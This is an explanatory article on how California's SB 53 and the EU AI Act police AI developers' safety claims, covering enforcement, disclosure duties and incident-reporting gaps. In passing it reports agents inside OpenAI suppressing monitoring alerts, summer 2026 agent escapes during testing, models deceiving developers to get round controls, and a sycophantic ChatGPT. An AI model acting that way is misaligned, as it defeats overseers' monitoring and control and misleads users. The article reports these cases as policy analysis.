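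California appears to have imposed no public penalty under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said a passage in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's Preparedness Framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but the front page of his complaint cited the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

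### What the European Commission can do

In the European Union, a developer risks more by misleading the regulator than by misleading the public. The AI Act has no direct equivalent of SB 53's rule on false statements, though other EU laws cover deceptive advertising. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

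The Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI two requests each for information about the summer's break-ins and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It has not fined either company or accused either of a breach.

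A formal case would face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, the Commission will find it much harder to police developers' claims about how they contain unreleased models.

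### Does liability make developers say less?

A company's lawyers can respond to these laws by removing every sentence that someone could prove false. The public would lose useful claims like "our filters block 99% of attempts," which create legal risk for the company, and be left with statements like "we take safety seriously," which are too vague to be useful or to be proved false. OpenAI's dispute with the watchdog suggests that unclear wording already protects companies, because it is hard to prove that a company broke an ambiguous framework or misled anyone about following it.

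A developer's honest disclosures can also become evidence in a lawsuit against it. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and California cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that investigated and published less would have given the states less to quote.

Developers have so far kept publishing safety information. Anthropic published a long risk report in August, eight months after SB 53 took effect, and included the correction about its filters. But eight months is a short time, and no court had yet made a developer pay for a false safety claim. Lawyers may become more cautious after the first big judgment. Outsiders also can't see which sentences lawyers have already removed.

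SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith mistakes should reduce the incentive to stay silent. Consumer-protection law also makes silence risky, because leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", and Texas says the company failed to disclose the risks of relying on language models.

Mandatory disclosure goes further by making it illegal to withhold some information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments for new models and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A developer with bad results must then publish them, withhold them illegally, or lie and risk a penalty. About every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models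 they use internally. The California Legislature exempted those summaries from public-records requests, so the public can't read them.

These duties do less to prevent vagueness, since a developer can still publish its scores without saying what score would have been too high, as OpenAI did with o3. Legislators could require developers to name that score before they run the test.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests and, as far as is known, injured nobody, so a developer that did not report one might not have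 broken this rule.
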